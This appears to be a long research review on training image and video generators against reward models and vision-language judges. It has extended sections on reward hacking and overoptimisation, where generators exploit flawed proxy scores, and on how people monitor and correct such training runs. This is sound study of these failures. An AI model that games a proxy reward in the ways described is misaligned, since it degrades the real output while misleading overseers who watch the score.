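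λ · Σ |w_j| − Σ over pairs of ln logistic( Σ w_j · d_j )

The first term adds a penalty of λ for each unit of weight, so a rule that contributes little to the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero. The second term is the usual loss for predicting votes, although the published formula leaves out its minus sign, an omission that would reward wrong predictions. The program then keeps only the rules with the largest positive weights.

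Suppose two rules remain, "Every requested object is visible" with a weight of 2 and "Structures look sound" with a weight of 1. One lighthouse image scores 0.9 and 0.6 on them, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. The weighted difference is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2, or 0.6, so the model predicts that a person would choose the first image about 65% of the time. A developer can see that the first rule decided the result.

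The method also depends on more human data than the 256 pairs, because it uses an existing reward model to estimate which pairs have clear winners. Such models are usually trained on many thousands of votes.

Kao and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the learned rules. For each of 20 prompts, 30 annotators chose among pictures from four generators: the original, one trained with an ordinary reward model, one trained with rules from an older method, and the new version. They chose the new version 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The stated 95% interval is 40.7% to 48.9%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the interval treats all 600 choices as independent when there were only 20 prompts.

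### How often judges agree with people

Kao and colleagues also compared judges on two sets of human choices. The learned rules in this table come from HPSv3's training data, and the figures are percentages of pairs on which the judge and the human label agreed:

| Judge | Form of verdict | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | HPSv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Score learned from votes | 59.4 | 74.0 |
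| UnifiedReward | Score learned from human labels | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Comparison | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Weighted rules | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Comparison | 70.8 | 65.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Weighted rules | 70.8 | 70.0 |

HPSv3 predicts votes much better when they resemble the votes it was trained on. Gemini does well on the new benchmark without being fitted to votes. Adding the learned rules raised its score by 4.4 points on the HPSv3 test but did not improve it on the new benchmark. Perhaps the judge learned from the rules what HPSv3's annotators in particular cared about.

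Models and people can give similar overall ratings for different reasons. In September 2025, Parthasarathy and colleagues published a comparison of models from 2024 with AI researchers who had rated pairs of images on seven scales. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.46, and PickScore's at 0.50. College students' ratings of a subset correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the scale. The models were best at judging whether the requested objects were present, which was the quality least related to people's overall ratings but closely related to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

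#### Small defects

Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested anatomy on its own, using pictures of a 3D human body. Half the bodies had normal joints and half had impossible ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A human evaluator classified 78.2% correctly, GPT-4o 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%. Even a model trained for the task reached only 57.6%. The models often rejected normal bodies in energetic poses, such as kicking a football. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles, but their verdicts did not clearly improve.

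Those models are old, and newer ones do better on checklist questions. Ban, Xie and colleagues had an annotator answer 1,810 questions about 100 pictures. Gemini-3-Flash gave the same answer 93.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%, though a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored about 70%. Errors matter most when something is wrong with the picture. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B accepted 15% to 19% of the details that the annotator had marked as wrong, and an older open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, accepted about half. The pictures had about five such faults each, so even the better judges missed nearly one per picture.

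One prompt asked for the Hindu god Vishnu with eight arms, four from each shoulder. When Gemini-3-Flash received questions about the picture one at a time, it answered that there were four arms on the left and four on the right, but not eight in total. A program that averages the answers would give the picture two marks out of three, even though the answers contradict each other. Developers can measure such failures more directly by testing judges on pairs of images that differ only in a defect.

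There is less evidence about video, but VideoScore2's trouble with physics, described earlier, suggests that faults spread over several frames are at least as hard to detect as faults in a single image.

#### Judging the trained generator

Agreement on single pictures does not guarantee agreement on which generator is better. Ban, Xie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with their checklist and PickScore together, then compared it with six alternatives. People cast 1,899 votes on these comparisons without seeing Gemini's verdicts. The figures are win rates for the generator trained with the checklist:

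| Alternative | People | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with ImageReward | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Trained with four combined reward models | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Fine-tuned on its own best pictures | 64.9% | 74.2% |
| Trained with HPSv3 | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| Trained with PickScore | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| Original generator | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The checklist-trained generator won every comparison, whether people or Gemini judged, but often by different margins. Gemini's judgments overstated its advantage over HPSv3 by 14 points. In the comparison with the original generator, Gemini's result differed from people's by five points, slightly more than chance in the 760 human votes would explain. A developer could use Gemini to find out which of two very different generators people prefer, but not to decide between two that are a few points apart.

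### Where people remain

| Judge | Source of the criteria | Human preference data | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA in DDPO | One question chosen by researchers | None | None required |
| UnifiedReward | Implicit in the labels | Comparisons and ratings | None required to produce a score |
| AutoRubric-T2I | Rules that Gemini infers from human choices | 256 pairs, plus the data behind the reward model that selects them | 30 annotators compared the finished generators |
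| Arena-T2I Hard checklist | Questions that Gemini writes under researchers' instructions | None for the checklist | One annotator answered 1,810 questions; voters compared the finished generators |
| Checklists in Ban and colleagues' training project | Questions that Gemini writes under researchers' instructions | None for the checklists | Two researchers labelled the intent of 400 prompts; Arena voters compared the finished generators |

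All of these judges can score the pictures in an update without a person. The people who wrote the instructions are on the loop only if they could revise the questions during the run. Ban and colleagues revised their rewards between runs, adding detectors after an audit of the generator's failures.

### Whether a judge only relays human preference

The argument that a VLM judge merely relays human preference has some force, because the judge learned from text and pictures that people made, and its developers usually tuned its answers with human feedback. Gemini-3-Flash matched people on about 71% of pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 without learning from that benchmark's votes, so its knowledge of what people like must have come from people.

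If vision-language models reliably reproduced human preferences, they would agree on which generator is better. Gemini-3.5-flash and GPT-5.4 disagreed about whether the Arena reward model or PickScore had trained the better generator, so at least one of them did not match human preferences. Judges can also have consistent biases, such as a tendency to answer "yes" when a detail is missing, and training can reinforce these biases.

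Checklists can also depart from people's preferences by design. The image generator Recraft V4 ranked 29th in Arena's public vote but fourth of eleven on Ban, Xie and colleagues' benchmark. Part of the difference may come from the benchmark's unusually long prompts. But voters can also overlook a missing earring in a beautiful portrait, which a checklist would still count as an error. A developer may have good reasons to want the earring, in which case the checklist reflects the developer's priorities rather than the voters'.

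When a vision-language model judges whether an image contains a cat, preference hardly matters, and people can check the model's answer by answering the same question themselves. Whether one lighthouse is more beautiful than another depends only on what people think, so the model's verdict is a prediction of their opinion. Only new human votes on images from the current generator can show how good that prediction is.

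## Reward hacking: higher scores, worse images

A generator's average score can keep rising during training while its pictures get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a decline in performance on the true objective, which the developer cares about, caused by optimising an imperfect proxy reward. For a generator trained on human preferences, the proxy is the reward model's score, and the true objective is roughly that people like the pictures.

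The word "hacking" suggests intent, but none is needed. Each update makes high-scoring pictures more likely, whatever the reason for the high score.

### Errors, hacking and taste

Reward hacking occurs when training leads a generator to produce more of the bad images that the reward model overrates, so that the average score rises while the average quality falls. A reward model can also make errors without being hacked. ImageReward's rankings differ from annotators' on about a third of pairs, but if it overrates one bad image of a lighthouse, only that image's score is wrong.

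Differences in taste can be hard to distinguish from reward hacking. Suppose training makes every sunset more vivid, and people who like muted colours complain. The developer may have favoured one group's taste over another's. But if the people whose votes trained the reward model also find the new sunsets too vivid, the score no longer predicts their preferences as it was built to do. The surest way to find out is to ask them. Many experiments instead check the images with another automatic measure, which can show that it disagrees with the reward model but not which of the two is wrong.

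### Why training finds a reward model's mistakes

Accuracy on held-out pairs measures mistakes on pictures like those people voted on, but training changes which pictures the generator makes. Suppose a generator draws three kinds of lighthouse:

- Ordinary ones, with a true quality of 0 and a score of 0. They make up almost 90% of its pictures.
- Good ones, with a quality of 2 and a score of 2. They make up 10%.
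- Garish ones, with a quality of −2 but a score of 4, because the voters saw almost no pictures like them. They make up one in 10,000.

A test set of 5,000 such pictures would probably contain no garish ones, so the reward model would look perfect. Now train the generator with a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible generator multiplies each picture's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one, as in the derivation of DPO. A weaker penalty gives the score more influence:

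| Penalty β | Good pictures | Garish pictures | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 44.9% | 0.3% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 82.0% | 4.5% | 1.82 | 1.55 |
| 1/3 | 70.1% | 28.3% | 2.53 | 0.84 |
| 1/4 | 25.1% | 74.8% | 3.49 | −0.99 |

At first, almost all of the improvement in score reflects better images. Between β = 1/2 and β = 1/3, the score rises by 0.7 while the generator loses about half of its gain in quality. At β = 1/4, its images are much worse than before training, yet its score is the highest in the table. An engineer watching only the score would not see that quality had started to fall.

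These mistakes are most likely where the reward model has the fewest votes to learn from. Fitting the model to votes corrects its scores for the pictures people compared, but does little to correct its scores for pictures unlike them. Training then moves the generator towards whichever unfamiliar pictures happen to score well. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in language models, where the late gains come from parts of the reward model that don't correspond to real use. For example, a long, confident answer can score well without being more helpful.

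The training method may also matter. Hong and colleagues cite a hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because they use the reward's gradient. That gradient can point to changes that raise the score but nobody would call improvements.

### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the rise and fall in language models. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, because the effects are small and the curve needs many measurements, which would have taken a very large number of human labels. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised against the proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

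Gao and colleagues did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Overoptimisation can occur with either method, so it can affect a developer who only picks the highest-scoring of many pictures without changing the generator.

They measured distance by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

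gold reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

where the original model's reward counts as zero, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The reward peaks when ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when ln d = a/b. So whatever the constants are, training that goes e (about 2.7) times as far as the peak cancels all the improvement. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and is back to zero when d is 7.4.

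The constants depend on the reward model's size and how much preference data it learned from. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit rule for the effect of data. A developer therefore can't use their results to calculate how many more votes would delay the decline by a given amount.

Methods like DPO show a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's comparisons as the true reward for language models and found that win rates followed the same formula. The formula had half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence, but a quadratic function of d fit about as well as the formula. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

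The gold model is also a single network that scores by one fixed standard, unlike a population of viewers. Both studies concern text. They give good reason to expect a peak when training an image generator, but they can't be used to predict where it will be.

### Early examples from DDPO

In 2023, Black and colleagues saw large side effects with very simple rewards. When they rewarded large JPEG files, DDPO filled the pictures with fine noise and sharp edges, which are hard to compress. When they rewarded small files, it removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. Both results are right if the developer wants only a certain file size, but they are failures if the developer also wanted a recognisable animal in its surroundings and left that out of the reward.

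Training an image generator to score higher on LAION's aesthetic predictor turned its naturalistic animals into artistic drawings. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork, so the drawings may match the raters' taste fairly well, but they would disappoint a user who wanted a photograph.

The run with LLaVA as judge is harder to interpret. It rewarded only agreement with the prompt, but nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like or artistic. Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Animals doing human activities, such as riding a bike, may have appeared mostly in cartoons in the pretraining data, in which case generating that content would also produce the style. Or LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, in which case the reward favoured them. Only the second would be a fault in the reward. One could test for it by checking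 whether LLaVA scores a cartoon higher than a photograph that matches the prompt equally well.

Black and colleagues chose not to study overoptimisation, which they describe as the generator moving so far from its original distribution that it is no longer useful.

### Four rewards for one generator

Hong and colleagues made a more systematic comparison. They trained DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of discrete pieces instead of denoising it, with four different rewards:

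- **HPS** is the HPSv2 preference model.
- **GDino** is Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there.
- **ORM** is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- **HPS + GDino** combines the first two.

Each run used the same prompts for about 3,000 steps and was scored on eight automatic measures. Training mostly improved the measures closest to the reward used. With GDino or ORM, the scores for matching objects rose while those for aesthetics and human preference fell. With HPS, the pattern reversed, and the measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. PickScore and UnifiedReward, which none of the runs trained on, did not improve consistently with any reward.

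The pictures also changed in recognisable ways, which the table lists alongside results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world, such as one for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. The WISE figures are GPT-4o's overall scores for the pictures, multiplied by 100. Before training, the small version of Janus-Pro scored 27.8 and the large version 46.9.

| Reward | Typical change in the pictures | Small version | Large version | Large version, with ArtifactReward added |
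|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Vivid, oversaturated colours; less accurate objects and positions | 35.9 | 45.1 | 48.8 |
| GDino | Simple scenes centred on objects; less variety and realism | 32.9 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| ORM | The same as with GDino | 37.0 | 48.5 | 51.2 |
| HPS + GDino | Still oversaturated and unrealistic | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.3 |

The clearest case of reward hacking here is the large version trained on HPS. The beauty score given by GPT-4o rose from 55.3 to 65.3, but its realism score fell from 54.7 to 47.5, and the overall score fell too. Every run with the small version scored higher than the original on WISE, although Hong and colleagues describe reward hacking across all the settings. A narrow reward can evidently introduce new faults and still make a weak generator better overall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a stricter definition of overoptimisation,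 under which any further rise in the proxy lowers the true reward. If GPT-4o's overall score were the true reward, the small runs would not meet that definition.

#### Malformed objects

With each of the four rewards, the pictures contained structural artifacts, such as tennis rackets with impossible shapes, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues conclude that none of the rewards reliably measures whether objects are put together properly.

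To test this, they collected 202 pairs of pictures with human labels. Each pair had one clean picture and one with artifacts for the same prompt. A tie counts as half a success in the accuracy column:

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
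| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor preferred the flawed picture more often than chance would explain, so training on it could make artifacts more common. When GDino and ORM gave different scores, the clean picture usually won, but they gave most pairs the same score. A detector checks for the requested objects, so it can score a picture the same whether or not one of them is bent, and a tie gives training no signal to correct the flaw.

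#### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward scores a picture by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues started with a one-line question and refined it on about 200 labelled pictures. In each round, a program found the pictures with wrong answers, had a model explain the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best predicted the labels. One refined version mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and asks the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

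The 80% figure may be too high. Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept the pictures they used to refine the question separate from the 202 test pairs, so the two sets may overlap. If they do, the question may partly fit peculiarities of those pictures, an advantage the other scorers did not have.

The training results are better evidence because they come from new images and different judges. Adding ArtifactReward raised the realism scores that GPT-4o gave in all four settings and for both sizes of Janus-Pro. Combined with HPS, it raised the larger model's realism score from 47.5 to 66.1 but lowered its beauty score from 65.3 to 58.2. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower beauty score to less exaggerated colour. No people compared the trained generators, so viewers might prefer the more vivid versions despite their artifacts.

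### Preference rewards alone on newer generators

Janus-Pro is far from the best generator available, so its faults might say little about stronger ones. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 on a preference reward without the checklists that they used in their main runs. The figures are win rates over the generator before training, so 0.5 means no change:

| Generator | Reward model | Judged by Gemini-3.5-flash | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
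|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Ideogram-4 | Arena | 0.266 | 0.285 |
| Ideogram-4 | PickScore | 0.334 | 0.403 |

On FLUX.2-dev, the two judges disagree about which reward did harm. For each reward, one judge found no clear change and the other found a decline. This could be reward hacking or a difference in the judges' preferences. On Ideogram-4, both judges preferred the original by a wide margin with either reward. Ideogram-4 started with the higher rating from Arena's voters, so it may have been harder to improve and easier to damage.

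Ban and colleagues had found that post-training damaged Ideogram-4's ability to write text in pictures, so they added a reward for legible text to every run with that model, alongside the preference reward. All the results come from a single random seed, and people did not judge these particular generators.

In the FLUX.2-dev comparisons, when Gemini judged only which picture followed the prompt better, both trained generators won less than half the time, and their win rates kept falling as training continued. On aesthetics, the generator trained with the Arena model did at least as well as the original. Ban and colleagues argue that this happens because a single score lets gains in beauty, which are easier to make, offset missing content.

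Training on the checklist alone did not work either. The win rate was about 0.37 with both judges, and the pictures lost detail and left out requested styles and scenery. Combining a preference reward with the checklist led to another fault. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator drew the shapes but also put a solid wooden horse on the table, perhaps because a solid toy is easier for a judge to recognise.

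Kao and colleagues give a similar example from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The prompt was for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person who was not in the prompt, and the picture still got a high HPSv3 score. They say standard reward models tend to overvalue pictures centred on people, along with bright light, high contrast and sharp detail.

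Kao and colleagues also tested the generator on two benchmarks. Training on HPSv3 raised its score on TIIF, a test of following instructions, from 65.3 to 68.8 for short prompts. But its score on UniGenBench++, which covers similar abilities, fell from 61.0 to 58.8, a decline that testing on TIIF alone would have missed. The score for following a requested style fell by 6.4 points, and by 9.0 points for long prompts.

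### Video

Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and expressiveness in video. The safest way to keep a clip consistent is to keep it still, so a reward that favours steady frames could train a generator to produce clips that barely move.

*PhyMotion* comes close to showing reward hacking, because its trained generator produced less movement. But annotators still preferred its clips, so they may have found the loss of movement acceptable. In the VideoReward team's steering experiment, motion improved while agreement with the prompt declined. VideoReward itself was the judge, though, so the experiment cannot show whether its scores had diverged from human opinion.

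Neither case is as well documented as the ones for images. A stronger test would be to save copies of a video generator throughout a training run and have people compare clips from each. If the reward kept rising after people's ratings had peaked, that would be reward hacking. The raters could also say whether the clips had become too still.

### What automatic remedies have fixed

A KL penalty keeps the generator's images close to those it made before training, where the reward model is more likely to be reliable. It prevented oversaturated colours in DPOK's experiments and, in a modified form, grid-like artefacts in the *UniGRPO* experiments.

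The penalty does not correct the reward model. In the lighthouse example, a strong penalty prevents the garish pictures but also much of the possible improvement, while a weak one allows the garish pictures. If the true reward depends only on distance from the original, as in Gao and colleagues' formula, a penalty can help training stop at the peak but cannot raise the peak. Ban and colleagues' preference-only runs included a small KL penalty and still got worse. A larger penalty might have limited the damage, but they did not report testing one.

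Early stopping means keeping a copy of the generator from before the decline. It works only if the generator improves first and someone can recognise the best copy. Ban and colleagues saved copies of FLUX.2-dev after 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 updates and reported the best of the five, so the win rates in the table already include a form of early stopping. With the Arena reward, Gemini rated the best copy about as good as the original. With PickScore, the generator was already worse than the original by the 30th update. An earlier copy may have been better, but the reward score would not have identified it.

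Combining several rewards has given the most encouraging results, though these depend heavily on which rewards are used. The large version of Janus-Pro scored higher on WISE when trained with HPS and GDino together than with either alone. Training with both still produced malformed objects, because neither reward penalises them. A second reward helps only if it gives low scores to the bad images that the first one overrates.

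Ban and colleagues' results varied widely with the choice of rewards. They trained FLUX.2-dev with a published recipe that uses PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity, and adds an object or text-reading reward at some stages. With Gemini as the judge, the resulting model had a win rate of 0.290, well below that of the run on the Arena preference reward alone. Combining the Arena reward with the checklist for requested content gave 0.589, and adding the checklist for unwanted additions raised this to 0.642. When they applied the second checklist to every prompt, instead of only to those that called for strict adherence, the win rate fell to 0.605 and some backgrounds became flat white.

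People confirmed part of this improvement. In Arena's blind public vote, FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1133 to 1190 after training with the preference reward and both checklists. The vote did not include the generators trained with only the preference reward, so it does not measure how much each reward contributed.

ArtifactReward is a narrower remedy that penalises one fault people had already noticed and labelled. Such corrections can leave other faults in place. In the language-model experiments with methods like DPO, correcting for the tendency towards long answers changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the original model, but did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Ban and colleagues audited the failures of the FLUX.2-dev generator that did well in Arena's vote and found that even it sometimes wrote gibberish on objects when the prompt had asked for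 no text.

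## How people supervise a training run that scores itself

When a program scores its own samples, training can run from start to finish without anyone looking at a picture. Each of Ban and colleagues' runs on FLUX.2-dev could make up to 150 updates, with 1,152 new pictures per update, or about 173,000 in all. At five seconds per picture, one person would need 240 hours to look at them all. A supervisor therefore has to choose a few pictures and numbers to watch, and decide what to do if something looks wrong.

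### What a supervisor can watch

The reward graph is quick to read, but training pushes it up whether or not the pictures improve. A slightly better check is the average score on prompts not used in training, which shows whether an improvement carries over to new prompts. For the language model *Rufus-Air* (2026), developers measured this score every five updates, tracked the length of the answers, and released the version from iteration 29. But the same reward model scored both the training prompts and the new ones, so a mistake in it could raise both scores.

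Answer length was a useful addition because reward models for text often favour long answers. A developer of an image generator could plot average colour saturation, or the share of pictures that contain unrequested people.

A second reward model that isn't used in training can catch mistakes that only the first one makes. It helps less if both have the same weakness. For example, Hong and colleagues found that widely used reward models have trouble detecting malformed objects.

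A program can also look for statistical signs of reward hacking and stop the run when it finds them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested this on a language model (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Automatic stopping improved the results of an ordinary reward model more than a KL penalty did, as judged by GPT-4. The supervisor then chooses the threshold for stopping and checks that the alarms reflect real reward hacking.

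People can look at fresh samples, where they may notice a fault that nobody had thought to measure. It helps to use the same few prompts and the same starting noise each time, because any change in the pictures must then come from the new weights. People can also compare pictures from the new and original generators without knowing which is which. This blind comparison comes closest to measuring what the developer wants, but it takes the most human time. Ban and colleagues used a VLM judge to compare their saved copies, and put only a few finished generators to a public vote.

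### What a supervisor can do

The table matches the main interventions to the three ways of being on the loop:

| Action | Effect | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run when the samples get worse | Prevents further updates | Synchronous |
| Go back to an earlier saved copy | Discards the later updates | Asynchronous |
| Change the reward or the prompts after reviewing results | Changes what later updates favour | Asynchronous |
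| Collect votes on recent pictures and refit the reward model | Corrects scores for the pictures that the generator now makes | Asynchronous |
| Set a KL penalty, a stopping rule or a cap on the reward, and revise it as results come in | Limits what training can do | Anticipatory |

If the run waits for the new votes before it continues, the voters as a group are in the loop, because training cannot finish without them.

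An engineer who stops a training run early is a necessary cause of the exact weights it produces. Baum and Laux still count her as on the loop, because the run would have produced some weights without her.

Changing the training prompts can affect the result, as can changing the reward. Ban and colleagues got a result 3.6 percentage points worse when they trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts from Arena's users than when they trained on 10,000 filtered ones. The filter removed very short prompts, requests to edit an existing picture, and prompts that depended on obscure names.

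Models can take over much of this work. In *APT* (2026), a "diagnosis agent" evaluates the image generator in every round and reports the generator's weaknesses, and GPT-5.4 writes new training prompts aimed at them. The reports stay current as the generator changes, but supervisors have to check them as well as the images.

*EmoReward* (2026), which concerns emotion in generated video, changes how much each reward counts between runs without refitting any of them. The paper warns that doing this over many runs could rely on stale evidence and reinforce a reward's own errors. It suggests having people assess a finished generator and using their verdict to adjust the next run's rewards within fixed limits. The paper did not test this, and it would be hard to tell which reward caused a complaint such as "the faces feel cold".

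### The Arena audit

Ban and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they corrected a reward. After their first run on FLUX.2-dev with a preference reward and both checklists, they audited 205 failures of the best saved copy and found two recurring faults. The first was garbled or unrequested text, such as strings of letters on a napkin when the prompt had not asked for any writing. The second was a drift towards photorealism. When a prompt asked for the style of the children's book illustrator Elsa Beskow, the trained model produced something close to a photograph, although the original generator had kept the style.

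It is unclear how much of this audit people did, because Ban and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 205 cases or who examined them. Gemini, their VLM judge, had counted 204 clear losses to the original generator on the 1,000 validation prompts, so nearly all the cases were probably chosen from those losses. If so, the audit could find faults only in pictures that Gemini had already marked down. The only human audit that the paper documents is the check of 400 prompt labels described earlier, which did not examine these failures.

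For each fault, Ban and colleagues added a detector, a question that the VLM judge Qwen3.6-27B answers during training. The text detector's question is whether a single picture is free of garbled, misspelled or meaningless writing. The photorealism detector needs two pictures, because it is hard to tell from one whether a drawing has become too realistic. The judge compares the new picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt, once in each order.

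Photorealism is a fault only if the prompt asked for something else, so Ban and colleagues used a Gemini model to choose beforehand which detectors to apply to each prompt. When they skipped this step, the win rate over the original generator fell from 0.635 to 0.559 with the Arena reward model but hardly changed with PickScore.

#### The veto

A detector acts only on the preference reward. Let z be a picture's preference score after the program has subtracted the batch average and divided by the batch's standard deviation. Let v be 1 if any applicable detector finds a fault, and 0 otherwise. The program replaces z with

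z − v · max(z, 0)

If z is 1.2 and a detector fires, the reward becomes 1.2 − 1.2, or 0. If z is −0.4 and a detector fires, the maximum of z and 0 is 0, so nothing is subtracted and the reward stays at −0.4. When no detector fires, the rewards stay at 1.2 and −0.4.

The veto can thus remove a faulty picture's preference reward, but it adds no reward for a clean one. An alternative is to add a separate reward for passing the detectors, which would give the generator another score to exploit. When Ban and colleagues tried this, the win rate with Gemini as the judge was 0.526, compared with 0.635 for the veto. With PickScore in place of the Arena model, the win rates were 0.419 and 0.571. GPT-5.4 also favoured the veto in both cases. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large and consistent.

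Rescaling may be part of the explanation. Suppose 95% of pictures pass, and the program rescales the pass-or-fail reward like the others. A picture that passes then gets 0.23 and one that fails gets −4.4, a penalty large enough to outweigh the picture's other rewards, even when the detector is wrong.

Despite its name, the veto doesn't always stop training from favouring a flawed picture. Suppose four pictures for one prompt do equally well on the checklists and have preference rewards of 1.2, 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4, which average 0. If the first contains gibberish, the veto cuts its reward to 0 and the average falls to −0.3. The picture's lead over the average shrinks by three quarters, from 1.2 to 0.3, but the update still makes pictures like it a little more likely.

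#### Whether the audit improved the generator

After training a second generator with the detectors, Ban and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the first. Both runs had trained LoRA matrices on top of the same frozen generator, so the average adds half of each run's changes to the original weights. The table gives win rates over the original FLUX.2-dev for each judge and preference reward, and the scores from Arena's blind public vote:

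| Version | Gemini, Arena reward | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena reward | GPT-5.4, PickScore | Public vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | – | 1132.8 |
| First run | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 | 1190.3 |
| Second run, with detectors | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 | No vote |
| Average of the two | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 | 1202.1 |

The corrected run did not beat the first. The difference between 0.635 and 0.642 is well within the uncertainty, and both runs had a win rate of 0.563 on 791 prompts from another benchmark.

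The second run did fail on different prompts. It clearly lost on 234 validation prompts, only 92 of which the first run had also lost, so it avoided 112 of the first run's losses but added 142 of its own. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3% in the first run, which suggests that the text detector worked. Ban and colleagues do not report how often gibberish or unwanted photorealism appeared before and after the correction, which would have been the most direct test.

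Averaging gave the best result in every column. Ban and colleagues attribute this to combining runs with different rewards. As a control, they averaged two saved copies from the second run alone. With Gemini as the judge, the control scored 0.644 with the Arena reward and 0.561 with PickScore, compared with 0.660 and 0.626 for averaging across runs. The Arena difference is too small to be much evidence for their explanation, but the PickScore difference is much larger.

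However, two copies from one run share most of their training, so they will differ less than copies from separate runs. A better control would average two separate runs that both lacked detectors. If that also reached 0.660, the benefit would come from having a second run, whatever its reward, and not from the audit.

The human votes are also only weak evidence that the audit helped, though they are good evidence that the whole recipe improved FLUX.2-dev. The model gained 57.5 points from the first run, before the audit. The average added another 11.8, which means voters would prefer it to the first version in about 52 of 100 comparisons. That gain is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 13 points on the final score. People never voted on the second run by itself, so it is unknown how they would have judged the detectors' effect alone.

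Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking after the first run with Ideogram-4 and did not train a second. That was sensible given the FLUX.2-dev results, which showed that a correction can introduce as many failures as it removes.

### Refitting the reward model as the generator changes

Detectors correct faults that someone has already identified, while refitting the reward model on recent pictures can correct its scores more generally. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which concerns language models, explains why a reward model can go out of date even if it was first trained on unlimited data. If the model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, training finds the best approximation for the outputs in its training data, but a different approximation may be best for later outputs.

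Suppose people's liking for a picture is 2s − s², where s is its colour saturation, so liking rises until s is 1 and then falls. Suppose also that the reward model can only represent a straight line. If the first pictures have saturations spread evenly around 0.5, the best line has a slope of 1, so training makes the pictures more vivid. Once their saturations are spread evenly around 1.5, the best line has a slope of −1, but the old reward model still rewards more colour. A few hundred votes on the new pictures could reverse its slope, while a million more on the first pictures would not change it.

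The direct remedy is to repeat the whole process. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how the newly trained model generates outputs, people label them, developers refit the reward model on those labels, and training continues against the new version. It calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this loop using labels from a larger reward model instead of people.

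Other methods adapt the reward model without new votes. In language-model experiments, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapts the reward model to the latest outputs using the old preference labels, and reports faster training and better results on new prompts. For images, *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) refits the reward model to distinguish high-quality reference images from the generator's images. *AdaGen* (2026) uses a similar method with real images to stop the generator from overfitting to a fixed reward.

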